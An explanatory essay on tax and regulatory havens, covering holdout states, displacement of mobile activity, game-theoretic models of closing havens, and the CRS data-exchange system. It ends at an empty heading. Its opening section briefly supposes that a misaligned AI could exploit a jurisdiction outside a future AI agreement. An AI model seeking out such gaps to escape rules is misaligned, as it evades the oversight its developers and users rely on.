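# Safe-haven jurisdictions and the limits of near-universal agreements

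## What is a safe-haven jurisdiction, and when does one gap matter?

A safe haven, or haven for short, is a jurisdiction where people, money, ships or firms escape rules that most other states apply. A jurisdiction is any place with its own laws and authorities, sovereign or not. Shaxson (2019), writing for the IMF, cited a ranking of corporate tax havens by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, with the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands at the top. All three are British overseas territories. Switzerland and the United States led the same group's ranking for private wealth. Both lists are old now, but they show that havens need not be poor or lawless. People with money to hide want it to be safe. As Shaxson points out, many rich Nigerians might keep secret assets in Geneva or London, but few rich Swiss would keep theirs in Lagos. A criminal gang that wants the police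 to ignore it needs a different kind of haven.

People who use a haven are usually escaping a regime, which is a set of common rules that many states have accepted, together with the bodies that monitor and enforce them. A state that stays outside a regime, or refuses to carry out its central duty, is a holdout. Regimes on bank secrecy, money laundering, cybercrime and shipping now cover most of the world, yet much of what their founders wanted to stop continues in a few places. The same worry applies to any future agreement on artificial intelligence, since a misaligned AI (a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept) might also use a place outside the rules. There is a long record of people using havens, but the concern about AI so far rests on argument.

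### Why states can leave gaps

In August 1926 a French mail steamer, the Lotus, cut a Turkish collier in two on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that Turkey had no power to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague. In its 1927 judgment, the court held that the rules binding independent states come from their own will, expressed in treaties or generally accepted custom. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So a prosecutor in one country cannot send officers to seize a suspect or a server in another, however good the evidence.

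Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty likewise creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the outside state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty ratified by 190 states therefore imposes no obligations on a state that hasn't accepted them.

No higher authority can overrule a state's refusal to join an agreement. The economist Scott Barrett argues in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that, with no world government to enforce them, international arrangements have to be self-enforcing, so that each member finds it worthwhile to join and comply. Drafters can change the default, but participation remains voluntary. Most treaties bind only the states that opt in, whereas World Health Organization regulations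 bind every member that does not explicitly reject them.

### Four ways of leaving a gap

The simplest way for a country to leave a gap in an agreement is to stay out of it. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Barrett judged that the treaty, although in force, would not materially reduce greenhouse gases in the atmosphere without American participation. This kind of gap is at least easy to see, because anyone can read the list of members.

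Paper compliance, in which a state joins the regime and passes the required laws but does not apply them, is harder to spot. Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, reports a similar objection to the agreements in which many havens gave up bank secrecy. A foreign government must first identify the firm it is after, and havens have little incentive to collect accurate ownership records, so a treaty partner can make a valid request and still receive useless information.

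Delay can look much the same from outside, even when there is no bad faith. In 2021, more than 130 countries, including many havens, agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024, since updated) reports that 65 had drafted or enacted the legislation by August 2025. The number of countries that agreed is therefore about twice the number with legislation, even counting drafts.

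A state can also obtain a carve-out, which exempts it from rules that still bind a regime's other members. Kyoto had a very large one. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, relays his point that the treaty's limits applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, which gave more than 150 others an incentive to free ride, benefiting from the efforts of others without contributing. Carve-outs are awkward to criticise because there would often be no agreement without them.

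Some governments leave a gap unintentionally because they don't control their own territory. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests in its preface that smallpox may have been eradicated only because of a break in Sudan's decades-long civil war. Threats would have achieved little there. Anomaly draws on Barrett for the idea that when every country's contribution is necessary, each state has a reason to help keep the others stable.

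### How the efforts of states add up

How much damage one gap does depends on how the contributions of different states combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three rules for public goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from others and that one person's use does not diminish. Let xᵢ be what member i contributes and X the amount that everyone ends up with:

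- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule, because a tonne cut in one country counts as much as a tonne cut in any other. As Anomaly remarks, small emitters such as Monaco and Montenegro therefore hardly matter.

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) illustrates the weakest link with Hirshleifer's example of an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The lowest stretch determines how well the dykes protect everybody. Disease eradication works the same way. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to the Center for Global Development (CGD), and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two more years of searching. If one country had failed, the whole effort would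 have failed, and every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

Best-shot goods need only one capable supplier. For example, researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with money from a private American charity, and the whole world uses them.

Hirshleifer argued that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, even though any member can spoil the outcome, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this prediction. The island example suggests why. An islander who skimps on the dyke floods his own fields along with his neighbours', and nobody else's extra effort can make up for it.

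That reassurance does not apply to havens, because a haven gains fees, deposits or registrations from the gap it leaves in the rules, while most of the loss falls on other countries. In some economic models, the haven's gain grows as more states accept the rules.

### When one haven undoes the work of many members

One haven can undermine other countries' enforcement if the activity is mobile, meaning that people can shift it easily, and the haven has room for it. The activity can then move from a place that starts enforcing a rule to one that does not, which is called displacement. Without displacement, most of the activities that havens host would be sum problems. Each country that taxed its residents' foreign accounts, for example, would collect that much more revenue, whatever one small island decided. Barrett describes a version of displacement in pollution control, where countries that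 cut emissions raise their own industries' costs. This gives producers elsewhere an advantage, and their emissions rise.

If 190 of the world's 195 states join a regime and apply it faithfully, its reach by states (the share of states inside) is 97%. Its reach by activity (the share of the regulated activity that takes place under the rules) is also 97% if the activity was spread evenly across states and stays where it is. But if, to pick an illustrative figure, 30% of the activity inside the regime can easily move to the other five states and does, reach by activity falls to about 68% (0.974 × 0.7 = 0.682) with no change in membership.

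If a share s of all activity starts inside the agreement and a fraction m of that share can move to havens, s(1 − m) remains inside once everything that can move has moved. If the havens have room for only an additional share K of all activity, the amount that remains is s minus the smaller of sm and K.

| Case | Reach by states | Reach by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 190 states join, nothing moves | 97.4% | 97.4% |
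| 190 join, 30% can move, ample room in the other five | 97.4% | 68.2% |
| 190 join, 30% can move, room for only 5% of the world total | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| 194 join, 30% can move, ample room in the last state | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| All 195 join | 100% | 100% |

Persuading four of the five holdouts gains the regime less than 1.5 percentage points, while persuading the fifth adds another 30. This is close to a weakest-link problem, but not quite one, because the 70% that cannot move stays under the rules whatever the last haven does. A tax authority that collects 70% of what it is owed is far better off than one that collects nothing, whereas a smallpox campaign that clears 70% of countries has not eradicated the disease.

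A haven also needs room for the activity that moves there, a condition people tend to forget. With ample room, five havens would go from under 3% of the world's activity to about 32%, some twelve times their original share. If only one haven remained, it would have to take in nearly sixty times its original share. No small country could host that many factories, but it could easily record that much profit on paper. Wilson reprints figures from 2009 in which the profits of US-controlled companies came to 646% of GDP in Bermuda and 547% in the Cayman Islands, against 7.6% in Ireland and 3.5% in Switzerland. The data are old, but profits at six times a territory's annual output cannot have come mainly from work done there. An AI developer would be harder to host because it would need compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which advanced AI systems are trained and run. A state with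 no compute could offer little beyond permissive law.

The assumption that activity was spread evenly across countries is also unrealistic. If a very large economy stays out of an agreement, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol, much of the activity is uncovered from the start, even if none of it moves. But an agreement with few members may cover most of an activity if those members host nearly all of it.

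Other harms spread from the country where they begin to all the rest, so a single unguarded country is enough to cause them, even if nobody moves there to exploit it. Barrett's examples are drug-resistant germs, which travellers carry abroad from any country with careless prescribing, and a pathogen that a terrorist releases.

### What moves in four regimes

In tax, deposits and profits move between jurisdictions. Tax authorities automatically exchange data on foreigners' financial accounts under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The minimum tax deals with company profits, which multinationals can book in a low-tax place without moving the business there. Wier (2024), in *Corporate tax havens and their impact on development*, puts the revenue governments lose to such profit shifting at an estimated US$200 billion or more a year.

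Money launderers move payments and company identities. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for combating money laundering and publicly lists states that fall short. Its grey list covers states under increased monitoring, and its black list covers high-risk states subject to a call for action. Enforcement depends heavily on finding the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. That person can stay at home while the company changes its name and country.

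Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. Countries that join cybercrime treaties agree to outlaw such attacks and to help one another's investigators. But the criminals and their servers can move, and because they can reach victims on any continent over the internet, they lose little business by living in a country whose police leave them alone.

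A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship on the high seas just by registering it in another country. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in the Lotus case that a ship there is subject only to the authority of the state whose flag it flies, apart from certain special cases. Some countries run open registries, also called flags of convenience, which accept owners with no real link to the country and often supervise ships lightly. Countries can, however, inspect and detain foreign ships that enter their ports, which is called port state control.

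### Why users of havens come back

Most people who use a haven eventually need access to countries covered by the agreement. Shareholders want to spend their profits, extortionists want to convert ransoms into ordinary money, and ships have to unload their cargo. A chokepoint is a service that these users need and cooperating states control, such as dollar payments or port entry.

The Lotus judgment barred a state from enforcing its law on foreign soil, but held that a state may apply its law at home to acts abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. It found no such rule protecting the French officer in the case. Turkish police could arrest him in 1926 because his ship was bound for Constantinople. Later treaties removed most collision cases from the jurisdiction of the victims' state, but left port states with wide powers over ships that call at their ports.

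Whole regimes can use the same method. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ozone depletion is a sum problem, and displacement was an obvious risk because producers could relocate to developing countries outside the treaty. Members restricted trade with non-members and, under amendments of 1990, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Barrett credits this combination with bringing those countries in. Anomaly finds that explanation incomplete, because the banned chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas fossil fuels do not. His objection seems right, so a trade restriction that persuades a government to join when compliance is cheap may fail when compliance is expensive.

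One large state can sometimes operate a chokepoint alone. The *World Inequality Report* (2022) cites FATCA, an American law of 2010, as a good example of unilateral action on tax. Foreign banks that do not report their American customers face a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from the United States, and few international banks can do without those payments. Some holdouts give way and others persist partly because they differ in how heavily they rely on such services.

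Chokepoints also have gaps. Officials may not recognise a user who comes back from the haven. For example, a shell company with an unknown beneficial owner can pass through the dollar system looking like any other customer. And a user who can find everything he needs inside the haven doesn't have to pass through a chokepoint at all.

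## Why can staying out pay more as others join?

Havens compete with one another to sell a service. When one closes, some of its customers move to the others, which can then charge more. Each state that joins a regime may therefore increase the reward for staying out, and non-members of an AI agreement might face the same incentive. Economists have worked this out most fully for tax havens. In the model in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010), closing havens one at a time costs so much that the country attempting it is better off not starting.

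### One country and two havens

The model has one high-tax country, whose residents own all the capital, and two havens that hide capital from its tax office for a fee. Total capital is 1. The owners of a share s cannot or will not move it abroad. Shares h₁ and h₂ are tied to the first and second haven, perhaps by language, distance or a familiar legal code, so their owners choose only between that haven and home. The owners of the remaining share, m, put it wherever it is cheapest.

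The country first decides whether to pay either haven to close. It then sets its tax rate, which cannot exceed a political ceiling r. The havens still open set their fees, and every owner who can move does so if the fee is no higher than the tax. For simplicity, taxes and fees fall on the capital itself, not on the income from it.

In an example with s = 0.70, h₁ = 0.10, h₂ = 0.05, m = 0.15 and r = 0.40, both havens are open and the country taxes at the ceiling. Each haven would like to charge its attached customers the full 0.40, but has to undercut its rival to win the free capital. The larger haven can always ignore the free capital and earn h₁·r = 0.040. It will never charge less than 0.16, because below that fee it would earn less than 0.040 even if it won all the free capital (0.25 × 0.16 = 0.040).

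The smaller haven can take advantage of this by charging just under 0.16. It is then sure to win the free capital, and it earns h₁·r·(h₂ + m)/(h₁ + m) = 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032. In equilibrium both havens vary their fees unpredictably between 0.16 and 0.40, and on average the larger earns 0.040 and the smaller 0.032.

A haven with no rival can charge both its own customers and the free capital the full 0.40, earning (h + m)·r. If the larger haven closes, the smaller one's earnings rise 2.5-fold, from 0.032 to 0.080. If the smaller one closes instead, the larger earns 0.100.

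The country taxes at the ceiling only if it values public money highly enough. In this example the shadow price of public funds is 0.4, so a unit of revenue is worth 1.4 units of private income, because raising the money through other taxes would do damage. If the shadow price were below about 0.26, the country would be better off abolishing the tax while both havens were open, and the havens would have nothing to sell.

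### Paying the havens to close

A haven will close if the country offers it at least as much as it would earn by staying open. A joint offer, under which the country pays both havens or neither, costs 0.040 + 0.032 = 0.072. Neither haven can become the only one open, because if either refuses, both stay open.

If the country makes separate offers, the larger haven still accepts 0.040. But the smaller one can now expect 0.080 and won't accept less, so the total rises to 0.120.

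Closing both havens lets the country tax all the capital instead of only the immobile 0.70, which raises revenue from 0.28 to 0.40. The extra 0.12 is worth 0.168 at the shadow price. But residents who were paying 0.072 in haven fees now pay 0.120 in tax, so they lose 0.048. The net gain is 0.120. Since each unit of compensation costs the country 1.4, it will pay at most 0.120/1.4, or about 0.086, to have both havens closed.

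| Way of closing both havens | Paid to the larger | Paid to the smaller | Total | Within the 0.086 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint offer | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.072 | Yes |
| Larger first, then smaller | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 | No |
| Smaller first, then larger | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.132 | No |

The joint offer succeeds, but making the offers one after the other fails in either order. Closing only the larger haven leaves the country 0.048 worse off than leaving both alone. It collects an extra 0.040 in tax but hands all of it over as compensation, while its residents pay 0.120 in taxes and fees on capital that used to cost them 0.072.

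Closing the larger haven first is cheaper. The last haven open gets all the free capital as well as its own attached customers, so paying it to close costs less if it has few attached customers. Closing the smaller haven first saves 0.008 on the first payment but adds 0.020 to the second. Elsayyad and Konrad note that the information-exchange treaties of their day had mostly involved smaller havens.

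The contrast is sharpest when no capital is attached to either haven. The two then undercut each other until neither earns anything, so a joint offer closes both for nothing. But once one has closed, the other can charge all the free capital the full tax rate, and the country has to pay m·r to close it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Elsayyad and Konrad assume that the country pays havens to close, mainly because this keeps the analysis simple. If it threatened them instead, the last haven would still be the hardest to persuade. A penalty worth 0.032 is enough to close the smaller haven while both are open, but closing it after its rival has gone takes a penalty of 0.080. However, the government loses very little by making a threat that works, because it never has to carry out the penalty. A country that controls a chokepoint such as dollar payments may also be able to inflict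 a loss far larger than its own. The model is therefore a better guide to why the last haven resists than to whether a powerful country can make it give in.

The joint offer depends on promises from both sides. The country must not offer a separate deal when one haven refuses, and it has good reason to keep this promise, since in the model a separate deal leaves it worse off than no deal. The havens' promise to stay closed is harder to rely on. A haven could take the money and quietly keep serving customers, but the model assumes that this paper compliance doesn't happen. Both havens might also turn down a generous offer because each expects the other to refuse and sees no point in accepting. The country can avoid this by promising a small payment to any haven that accepts alone.

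The model also treats the high-tax countries as a single player, which they have never been.

A less obvious assumption is that the country counts the money its tax evaders save as part of national welfare, which is why it loses when haven fees go up. Closing both havens brings in 0.120, so for a finance minister who cared only about revenue, the joint offer would leave a profit of 0.048, and the sequence that starts with the larger haven would exactly break even. The sequence would still be much worse than the joint offer, but no worse than leaving the havens alone.

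With more than two havens, closing them may become expensive only later. Suppose there are three and no capital is attached to any of them. Closing one leaves two that still undercut each other until neither earns anything, so the first closure costs nothing and the price jumps only when a single haven remains. Early successes would then be a poor guide to how the campaign will end, as Elsayyad and Konrad also warn from their two-haven case.

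Finally, no new haven can open in the model. If one could, even the joint offer might fail. In the example, a haven that opened after the other two had closed would have all the free capital to itself and earn 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.060, and the country would have to start paying again.

### When higher fees put customers off

Slemrod and Wilson (2006), in *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens*, agree that the remaining havens gain when others close, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about whether closing only some havens is worthwhile. They call havens parasitic because havens live off other countries' tax revenue. In their model, many havens sell concealment services at a market price, and firms decide how much to buy. Closing some havens reduces supply and raises the price.

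The higher price discourages firms from hiding income, so governments can spend less on enforcement. Governments also raise taxes, which competition for capital had pushed too low, and provide more public services. High-tax countries therefore benefit from closing some havens, even if they can't close them all. This result depends on several conditions, including that governments were already spending something on enforcement and that tax competition had left public services short of money.

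The two models differ mainly in how customers respond to the fee. In Elsayyad and Konrad's, everyone who can move capital does so as long as the fee is no higher than the tax, so doubling the fee from 0.20 to 0.40 brings no capital home and only transfers more money from residents to the haven. In Slemrod and Wilson's, some firms stop using havens when the fee rises, and the lawyers and bankers who had been helping them can do productive work instead. Which model is closer to the truth presumably depends on the customer. A company comparing its tax saving with its legal bills will be sensitive to price, but someone hiding the proceeds of a crime may pay almost anything.

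Slemrod and Wilson also reach the odd conclusion that countries enforce their capital taxes too strictly. If all countries raised their tax rates and relaxed enforcement, more firms would want concealment and its price would rise, which would benefit every country. No country has a reason to do this alone, because its own effect on the price is tiny.

### Why small, well-governed states become havens

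In 2000 the OECD named 35 places as uncooperative tax havens, 27 of them island nations. By Slemrod and Wilson's count, their average population was 284,000 and together they held 0.15% of the world's people.

In their model, the cost of becoming a haven grows with population, while the benefit does not. A haven has to give up taxing capital sensibly at home, which costs each resident about the same amount whatever the size of the country. It sells its status as a jurisdiction, which a tiny country can offer as well as a large one. Fees of $100 million a year would be worth $1,000 to each resident of an island of 100,000 people, but only $2 to each resident of a country of 50 million. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, reports that registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500, plus $500 a year, and that the offshore sector supplied 33% of the territory's tax revenue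 in 2020.

Size matters in the same way when countries undercut each other's tax rates. Suppose a country with a tax base of 1 has a neighbour with a base of 100, and both tax at 40%. If the small country halves its rate, it loses 0.2 on its own base and makes up that loss once it attracts 1% of its neighbour's. If the large country halves its rate, it loses 20 and can gain at most 0.2. Laffitte cites a 1993 paper by Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen among the theoretical work that links small size to haven status. Wilson describes a related result of his own, in which a country that is small enough compared with its rival is better off than it would be without tax competition, while the large one is worse off.

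A small state may therefore have no interest in the general restraint that large states want. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, larger havens gain less from haven business, and the most populous one profits so little that it loses nothing by closing that business. The resulting higher price for haven services benefits everyone else, including the other havens. Small havens profit more and may lose if they have to stop. Both models therefore imply that a campaign should start with the larger havens, but Elsayyad and Konrad measure size by attached capital, while Slemrod and Wilson measure it by population. The Cayman Islands would come early under the first definition and late under the second.

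Many small countries are not havens, however, and quality of government seems to be part of the reason. In a 2009 study that Laffitte summarises, Dharmapala and Hines found that better-governed countries were more likely to be havens. They argued that good government probably came first rather than resulting from haven wealth, although a comparison of countries at one point in time cannot settle that. The finding fits Shaxson's point that people want their hidden money to be safe.

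### What happened when countries became havens

Most studies permanently classify a country as a haven or not. Laffitte instead dated 143 reforms up to 2000, including the laws that made 48 places into havens and the later laws with which they attracted more business. Much of the information came from guidebooks that tax lawyers wrote for people who wanted to use havens. The laws had a clear effect. Leaked records indicate that after a haven introduced the international business company, a tax-free company with few reporting duties and no local business, the number of offshore entities there rose by 640% within nine years.

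Laffitte measured demand as the average level of direct taxation in countries within 2,500 km of each potential haven, giving more weight to more populous countries. The leaked records support the use of distance, since a haven 1% further away had about 1% fewer links with a given country. Governments might change their taxes because of nearby havens, so Laffitte used only the changes in taxation that he could predict from shifts in democracy and in the political leaning of the head of government. A typical rise in demand nearly doubled the chance that a very small country would pass an offshore law, though from a very low starting point. The effect was weaker in larger countries and disappeared at about the size of the Comoros. Higher demand led new countries to become havens but had no clear effect on existing ones.

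To study competition between havens, he used the end of the British Empire in the Caribbean and the Pacific. After independence, former British colonies passed more offshore laws than other countries' former colonies did, and the date of independence probably had little to do with demand for havens. Existing havens nearby therefore faced new competitors for reasons outside their control. Each additional reform within 1,000 km was associated with a 3.7% fall in the number of entities registered in a haven. The established havens responded by passing new laws, often to enter new lines of business. In territories that never became independent, each nearby reform raised the territory's chance of passing a further reform in a given year by 1.2 percentage points.

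Haven laws were easy to copy because laws can't be patented. The British Virgin Islands passed its International Business Companies Act in 1984 and had more than 130,000 such companies ten years later, almost half of the market. Anguilla and the Bahamas copied the act nearly word for word. The least realistic part of Elsayyad and Konrad's model is therefore its assumption that no new havens appear. If the last havens became very profitable, other small states would have a reason to become havens too, and they could copy an existing law to do it.

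The evidence on how strongly havens compete is mixed. A typical haven saw about eight nearby reforms between 1945 and 2000. At 3.7% of business lost per reform, it would have lost roughly a quarter of its registrations if the losses compounded. But when Laffitte looked at deposits that reached Swiss banks through other havens, the share coming through havens that had opened before 1960 stayed at around 30% while newer ones grew. The newer havens seem to have expanded the market more than they took from the older ones. The strength of competition matters for the worked example because the argument against closing havens one by one depends on m, the capital that is free to go to either haven. If m were zero, closing one haven would not benefit the other, and separate offers would cost no more than a joint one.

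Laffitte also estimated that becoming a haven raised a country's GDP per head over the next ten years by about 40% compared with what it would otherwise have been, or 3.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Figures were available for only 15 of the 48 havens, including Hong Kong and Singapore, which had other reasons to grow fast. But a separate comparison of nine smaller havens with their neighbours gave a larger gain of almost 50%.

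That is a lot for a government to give up, although there are reasons to discount it. National accounts in very small states are often unreliable, and some of the income belongs to foreigners. But Laffitte also found that the share of land used for farming fell by 20% over 15 years, which suggests that the economy really changed. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Two earlier studies found that havens grew faster, while another found no direct link between their financial business and local activity.

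The size of the gain is puzzling because, in theory, countries should keep becoming havens until the last to enter gains nothing. Laffitte suggests that the 15 may be unusual, that no remaining country has the right characteristics, or that GDP overstates how much better off residents are.

### Can high-tax countries benefit from havens?

Some economists think havens benefit high-tax countries. Wilson describes James Hines's argument that havens let governments tax immobile investments at a high rate without driving away mobile ones. Multinationals lower their tax bills by shifting profits instead of moving their factories, so governments have less reason to cut tax rates for everybody. Hong and Smart showed in a formal model that havens may even lead a country to raise its corporate tax rate, if the rate was not too high to start with. Elsayyad and Konrad also cite Desai, Foley and Hines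 (2006) as suggesting that havens may bring benefits.

A government that wants to tax mobile firms lightly can do so openly, without havens. Slemrod and Wilson point out that this would save the money that firms spend on hiding profits and governments spend on finding them. They also doubt that havens help governments, since governments spend so much fighting them. Hong and Smart answer that tax officials cannot easily tell which firms are mobile. Havens partly solve that problem, because the mobile firms are the ones that go to the trouble of using them.

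Even if havens do sort firms in this way, taxing mobile firms lightly may be a bad idea when every country does it. In one version of a model by Wilson and Steeve Mongrain, where firms' moving costs are spread evenly, countries that offer foreign firms special rates collect only five-ninths of the revenue they would raise by taxing all firms alike. Special rates can raise more if many firms have very low moving costs. In another model, by Niels Johannesen, zero-tax havens take business from countries that had relied on moderately low tax rates. Those countries may then raise their own rates, possibly by enough to increase total revenue.

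All of these arguments concern companies that shift profits, often legally. They do little to justify a bank that hides a client's private fortune from the client's tax office.

When a new haven appeared within 2,500 km, Laffitte found no clear change in other countries' GDP or total tax revenue. The finding on revenue is weak, because taxes in those countries were already changing before the haven arrived. But six years later, the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on capital had widened by about 2% of net domestic product, from an average of about 4.5% in 2000. Governments seem to have made up what they lost on capital by taxing wages. This is much what one would expect from Hines's argument, since capital moves more easily than workers do, but the wage earners who now pay the difference might not benefit.

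## How far has the campaign against tax havens reached?

In August 2009, France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty to let French officials request information about Swiss bank accounts. Over the following months, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing what to do with two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager visited Switzerland and decided that leaving the money there and bringing it home were both too risky. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had not agreed to exchange information with France. The tapes became public, and the money eventually went back to France.

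*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) finds that the treaties of 2009 mostly pushed money from one haven to another. Governments have since added a much stronger system for private wealth and a separate one for company profits. The United States stays outside the system for private wealth and has obtained a partial exemption from the one for company profits.

### Twelve treaties

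From the late 1990s, the OECD asked havens to sign treaties to exchange tax information, but most refused until 2008. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened uncooperative havens with economic sanctions. The OECD required each haven to sign at least 12 treaties and listed 42 that had not. Within five days every haven had promised to sign 12, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

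Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of 2009. But a treaty counted towards the required 12 whoever the partner was, and almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries losing tax. Johannesen and Zucman point out that a full network between the 52 havens and the world's roughly 220 countries and territories would have taken about 11,000 treaties. A haven that stopped at 12 had covered about 5% of its possible partners.

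To see what depositors did, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from the main financial centres. The figures show, for every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, how much the residents of each country held in the banks of each of 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Their basic equation is:

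log(Depositsᵢⱼq) = α + β·Signedᵢⱼq + γᵢⱼ + θq + εᵢⱼq

Here i is the depositors' country, j the haven and q the quarter. Signed is 1 if the two have a treaty in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The term γᵢⱼ controls for anything permanent about a pair, such as distance or a common language, and θq controls for anything that affects all pairs at once, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient β is the change in deposits after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. For depositors from ordinary countries, β was −0.116, a fall of about 11%.

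This is the effect of the treaties only if deposits in both groups would otherwise have moved in the same way. Two checks support that assumption. Havens were no more likely to sign with countries whose deposits were already shrinking, and the treaties had no effect on the deposits that banks place with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion.

The 11% fall covers all depositors except banks, so it includes companies with no reason to fear a tax treaty. If tax evaders owned about half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman assume from Swiss and British figures, their deposits fell by about 22%. That is more than sceptics of the treaties had expected, but most of the hidden money still stayed where it was.

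Most of the money that did leave went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, but had no clear effect in havens that had one. The increase was 1.8% in havens that had also stayed out of the Savings Directive, a European scheme for taxing interest on foreign accounts.

Suppose French residents keep €100 million in havens, €10 million of it in Switzerland, and the two countries sign a treaty. The estimates that allow for shifting between havens imply that the Swiss deposits would shrink by about 14%, or €1.4 million, while the €90 million elsewhere would grow by about €1.1 million. Roughly four-fifths of the money that left Switzerland would then move to other havens. The estimates are not precise enough to rely on that fraction, but it is consistent with total deposits in the 18 havens that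 report to the Bank for International Settlements, which stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

A haven could therefore do well by signing as few treaties as the G20 would accept. Johannesen and Zucman take this as support for Elsayyad and Konrad's argument that one agreement with all havens works better than a series of separate ones.

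The deposit data are limited because they combine households with companies and record only the immediate owner of each account. If a French customer holds a Swiss account through a Panamanian company, the money is counted as Panama's. Almost a quarter of the deposits in havens were in the names of owners in other havens. The data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of what foreigners held in Switzerland.

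Some customers might have left their money in place and started to declare it, which would not change the deposit figures. Swiss records offer a partial test, because Switzerland published how much of the interest paid to residents of each EU country was declared to their own tax offices. French residents declared about 10% of theirs in 2011. The declared share rose across the EU from 2006 to 2011, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in the others. No comparable records exist for other havens.

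### Why exchange on request failed

The 2009 treaties required havens to answer questions, but only about particular people. A French official could not ask for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts. He had to name a taxpayer and already have a well-documented suspicion, which was hard to document when the evidence was in the bank he wanted to ask about.

The United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 tax treaties. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different one of these clients, the requests would have covered fewer than 5% of them.

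The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) covers 39 jurisdictions that received more than 18,000 requests for information in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84% of them within six months. This suggests that slow replies are not the main problem, at least today. Requests help officials confirm leads they already have, but they don't produce new ones.

Defenders of the system argued that even a small risk of detection would deter people. The fall in deposits suggests they were partly right, since some customers did react. But as long as other havens had no treaty with a customer's country, the customer could easily remove the risk by moving the money there.

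### From the bank to the tax office

In 2014 countries agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which gives tax offices financial account information before they decide whom to investigate, instead of after. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) explains how the standard works.

If a Danish resident has an account in Luxembourg, the bank has to identify her as a resident of another participating country and report her account to the Luxembourg tax authority. The report includes the balance, the interest and dividends, and the proceeds from any financial assets she has sold. Once a year, the Luxembourg authority sends this information to its Danish counterpart. Danish officials match the record to a taxpayer and can check whether she declared the income, even if they had no earlier reason to suspect her.

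If a company holds the account, the bank also has to find out whether the company is active, meaning it does real business, or passive, meaning it mainly holds investments. The company declares which it is, and the bank checks the claim against what it knows. A company is active if less than half of its income is passive, such as dividends and rents, and less than half of its assets produce such income. Banks must report a company's owners only if the company is passive.

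According to the OECD, 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging data by November 2025. In 2024 they sent one another information on more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion. Dnews' *Πιτσιλής* (2026) reports that Giorgos Pitsilis, the head of Greece's tax authority, was still citing those totals in October 2026. RegFollower, a regulatory news service, has newer figures for some regions. It reports that in 2025 Asian tax authorities received data on 76 million foreign accounts worth €4.1 trillion. For Latin America, it gives just over 5 million accounts and €463 billion.

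The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that another 13 jurisdictions have promised to start by 2028. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the Effective Implementation of the AEOI Standard*, some of the later entrants joined because the Global Forum, a body of more than 170 jurisdictions that monitors the standard, had identified them as relevant financial centres. The 2009 campaign had a fixed list of havens, whereas the Forum can add jurisdictions over time. This makes it harder for a new haven to take over the business of those that have started to report.

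Members do not automatically exchange data with every other member. In November 2026 the Swiss government approved Armenia and Rwanda as partners for exchanges from 2028, according to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026). An earlier consultation had proposed eight countries, including Cameroon, Senegal and Tunisia. Before sending any data, Switzerland will check that a partner can keep it confidential and secure.

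### Did evasion fall?

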